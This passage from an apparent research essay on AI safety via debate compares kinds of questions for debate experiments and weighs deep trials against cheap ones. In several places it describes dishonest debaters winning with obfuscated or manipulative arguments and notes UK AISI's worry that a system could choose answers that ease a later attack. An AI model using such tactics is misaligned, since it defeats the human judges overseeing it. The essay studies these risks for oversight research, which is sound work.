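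Real proposals rarely come with an identical copy that lacks the flaw. They may have several weaknesses that affect each other, or trade one advantage for another. *Tampered ML* therefore treats its accuracy figures as optimistic. It also notes that some choices between designs can only be settled by running both experiments and comparing the results.

### Realistic questions and plentiful ones

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) shows how hard it can be to get experts to agree on realistic questions. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a language model. Before they discussed the proposals, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion in pairs didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that the researchers were strongly confident about after discussion.

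Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the preferred answer about 77% of the time. Based on the study's schedule, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each usable pair. An experimenter can collect thousands of photographs for the single-pixel game in less time.

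The filtering also removed the closest pairs, where a researcher most needs advice. The "right" answer to each remaining pair is still one researcher's opinion, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was more useful.

Realistic debates between people also need expert debaters, who are scarce. Irving and Askell suggest counting knowledge of hobbies and sports, such as cricket, as expertise. They also warn that experts may have practised only telling the truth, which would make them poor liars.

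They advise starting with synthetic questions and moving towards realistic ones. Synthetic questions give researchers enough data early on, but don't show whether a success will carry over to realistic ones. Elasky and colleagues, for example, present their results on code and logic as a test of a narrow prerequisite for using debate in a safety case, not of the safety case itself.

### Fragile arguments and true answers

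Rules that reject unstable arguments exclude flaws that nobody can find, but they also exclude true answers with only fragile support, such as the claim backed by 55 of 99 papers. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

The loss could be large, because UK AISI expects most real tasks to include at least one unstable step, according to *Computational Complexity Theory*, its list of open research problems. For instance, a debater may have to spell out what the question means before presenting evidence. If the supply contract doesn't say which country's law applies, ten court rulings on cancellation may support each other perfectly and still be worthless because they come from the wrong country. The theorems behind prover-estimator debate assume that everyone already knows the right answer to such steps, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for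 debates in ordinary language.

Accepting fragile arguments lets a dishonest debater use obfuscated arguments again, but a developer who rejects them has to settle these questions some other way, perhaps with the ordinary human ratings that debate was meant to improve on. As a compromise, UK AISI hopes that rules aimed only at deliberate mistakes could demand less stability, based on the idea that accidental mistakes usually do less damage. It also suggests aiming for honesty instead of correctness. The current theorems guarantee nothing about a debate's outcome when no perfect answer exists, but better rules might at least get the model to give its real best guess. Both ideas still need precise definitions and proofs.

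### Short statements and full explanations

Word limits can stop a critic from winning through length, as Kenton and colleagues found, but they also cut off useful explanation. Carro and colleagues allowed only 100 words per turn to keep their human judges' attention, which gave each debater 300 words over three turns. At ten words per claim, that would be enough for only 30 claims. One of Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments had about that many when it was less than half finished.

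Recursive debate helps, but explaining even one step can take more words than the limit allows, as it did with the double meaning in the iceberg argument. Although both sides get the same word limit, it favours the side with the simpler argument, which may be the false one.

Carro and colleagues also required each debater to keep to one general position on the topic, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up arguing for the same view in different words. This makes the disagreement clearer for the judge, but it discourages an honest debater from conceding a fair point that seems to support the other side.

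### Leaving out questions that people get wrong

Experimenters may want questions that trigger known biases, to see whether debate corrects them, while developers who rely on debate would prefer to avoid such questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving's 2025 post, notes that UK AISI's safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate. The sketch therefore leaves out value judgments, so it can't support using debate to oversee decisions about hiring or medical ethics, for example.

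Limiting debate to research questions may not remove the biases either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Scientists usually correct such mistakes by testing and revising ideas. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, a company may release it before anyone finds the error.

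Rewording a question may lose less than excluding it. Irving and Askell suggest stating probabilities as frequencies, such as "10 people in 1,000", because this may reduce some known biases. When no wording works, they recommend waiting. They think people can delay most decisions affecting long-term safety and gather more information, unlike a driver whose brakes have failed, who must swerve immediately. Waiting is safer than trusting a biased verdict, but sometimes the delay does harm.

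### Six kinds of question compared

The main kinds of question that researchers have used or proposed for debate meet the requirements roughly as follows. Difficulty is rated "good" if judges often answer incorrectly on their own but can follow a good argument.

| Kind of question | Difficulty for the judge | Debaters' knowledge | Checkable facts | Tolerance of error | Supply | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
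| Single-pixel images | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Good | Poor |
| Hidden-story reading | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed |
| Physics puzzles | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| Competition mathematics | Mixed | Good | Good | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
| Disputed factual claims | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Research advice | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Unknown | Poor | Good |

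Competition mathematics only partly meets the difficulty requirement, because the judge used by Kenton and colleagues could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. Unfamiliar factual claims were hard for the people in the study by Carro and colleagues, but most of the AI judges already knew the answers. Research advice is hard to judge, but experts disagree about it too, so an experimenter can't easily tell a wrong verdict from a reasonable one.

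**Debaters' knowledge.** In the physics debates, the honest side knew the answer but often couldn't find the flaw in the opponent's argument. For disputed claims, ranking high on general leaderboards is weak evidence that a debater knows more than the judge about supersonic aircraft or mirror life. Debaters' knowledge is most doubtful for research advice. Claude Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Some of these misses may mean that the models' taste differed from the researchers', not that the models knew too little, but nobody has shown that AI debaters know more about such proposals than an expert judge.

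Judges can't always check the facts a debate depends on. A layperson can check a physics debater's arithmetic but not always the concept behind it. The judges of disputed claims had no direct access to the scientific sources. A judge of research advice can check what a proposal says but not how the experiment would turn out.

**Tolerance of error.** A photograph of a dog contains plenty of separate evidence, but a debate about it can end with a single pixel, and a debate about a story can end with a single quotation. A mathematical solution usually needs every step to be right, although a second method may confirm the result. The physics arguments often required judges to be almost certain of each step, though this low tolerance may partly reflect how people debated. Disputed claims tolerate error well only if the studies behind them are independent. Nobody has measured how often research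 advice has a stable argument.

**Supply.** There are many mathematics problems, but models already solve the easier ones and some answer keys contain errors. Disputed claims need careful screening.

Stories hidden from the judge, physics puzzles and competition mathematics each give up some realism. Debating a hidden story resembles overseeing a system that has read more documents than the judge, but not one that reasons better. Physics puzzles involve a real gap in understanding, but the experimenters chose them for their unusually clear answers. Mathematics is real work for AI systems, but a program can check the final answer to a competition problem, so a debate isn't needed to settle it.

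### Proof advice

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau offered textbook questions he called "proof advice" as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. The judge has to decide, without seeing the textbook, whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. These questions might combine a known answer with some of the judgment that research requires. Pfau expects models trained on checkable tasks to give usable answers to questions that are harder to check anyway, so for him the practical value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make those answers more reliable.

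For example, suppose theorem X says that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a highest value, and theorem Y, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, says that every bounded sequence of numbers has a subsequence that converges. The book uses Y to prove X. The honest debater explains that the proof chooses points where the function's values approach their least upper bound, uses Y to find a convergent subsequence of those points, and shows that the function reaches the bound at the subsequence's limit. The dishonest debater says the book instead uses a theorem about covering the interval with open sets, and presents that proof, which is also correct.

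If a question isn't about correctness, the debaters have no mistake to find and have to argue about style. But there is a good reason to avoid questions about correctness. As *Asking the Right Question* (2026) explains, once someone has written a theorem and its proof in the formal language Lean, a program can check the proof, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The program can't determine whether a different proof would have been better.

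These questions would meet several requirements at once. The experimenter can look up the answer in the book, and textbooks contain thousands of theorems. A mathematics student could follow both proofs without knowing which one the author chose. The debaters know the answer and can explain the mathematics.

Finding evidence for the judge is difficult. If the debaters may quote the book's proof, a line such as "by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem" answers the question, and the debate is no different from one about a hidden story. If they may not, the judge can check both proofs but can't check anything that shows which one is in the book, so the question becomes more like the hidden coin toss. A debater might say that one proof is shorter, more elementary and easier to remember, but short proofs often have all three qualities for the same reason, so together they may amount to only one piece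 of evidence.

Authors also don't always choose the most natural proof. One may pick a clumsy proof because a later chapter uses the same method. If authors chose the more natural proof 80% of the time, a judge with perfect taste would pick the book's proof on only 80% of the questions. On the rest, the honest debater would have to defend the worse proof. An experimenter could ask mathematicians which proof they prefer and keep only the questions where they agree with the book, but this would take expert time and leave fewer questions.

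A textbook also leaves out much of what a researcher needs to know, including the failed attempts they have to weigh when deciding what to try next. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) criticises mathematical datasets for pairing theorems with finished proofs and omitting how mathematicians found them. Well-known textbooks may also be in an AI judge's training data, in which case experimenters would need new or obscure ones.

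UK AISI points out that when a task has many acceptable answers, a system could choose the one that serves some other purpose, such as making a later attack easier. A proof-advice question has one right answer, so even a successful test would not show whether debate would prevent this in real research advice.

### A few deep debates or many cheap ones

Barnes and Irving's case for a few deep debates with trained judges is stronger if the training has lasting benefits. Irving and Askell cite research showing that a short course on probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later, and they hope for "superjudges" who are as good at judging debates as the best amateur forecasters are at predicting world events. Researchers who study fewer cases closely can also see how people succeed or fail. Bowman and colleagues used only 100 questions per condition because they valued quality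 over quantity, and they learned that participants caught the model's mistakes by asking about each possible answer separately and restarting the conversation in between.

Large, cheap experiments can detect effects that a small team would miss. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 to judge one debate in about fifteen minutes. They found an 8.6-point shift towards manipulative arguments, which would change fewer than two verdicts in a set of 20 debates, too few to notice. But the experiment used only four stories, so it covered a narrow range of questions despite its many judges.

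The two approaches also require different kinds of judges. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. This makes the statistics cleaner, but every judge is a beginner, whereas a developer would probably employ experienced ones. A small group of trained judges is closer to real use, but its members may pick up the same habits and blind spots from their training.

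Deep debates should probably come first when researchers are designing the rules. If a determined liar can win reliably, the average accuracy of hundreds of beginners matters little. UK AISI also recommends small trials to improve the design of experiments, and cites the OpenAI debates, where dishonest players found ways to beat the rules. Once dishonest players fail to beat a set of rules, cheap experiments can measure smaller effects, such as biases or the benefit of combining verdicts. For research advice, there are currently only 92 usable pairs of proposals, too few to measure small differences reliably however many judges take part, so researchers might as well study each debate closely.
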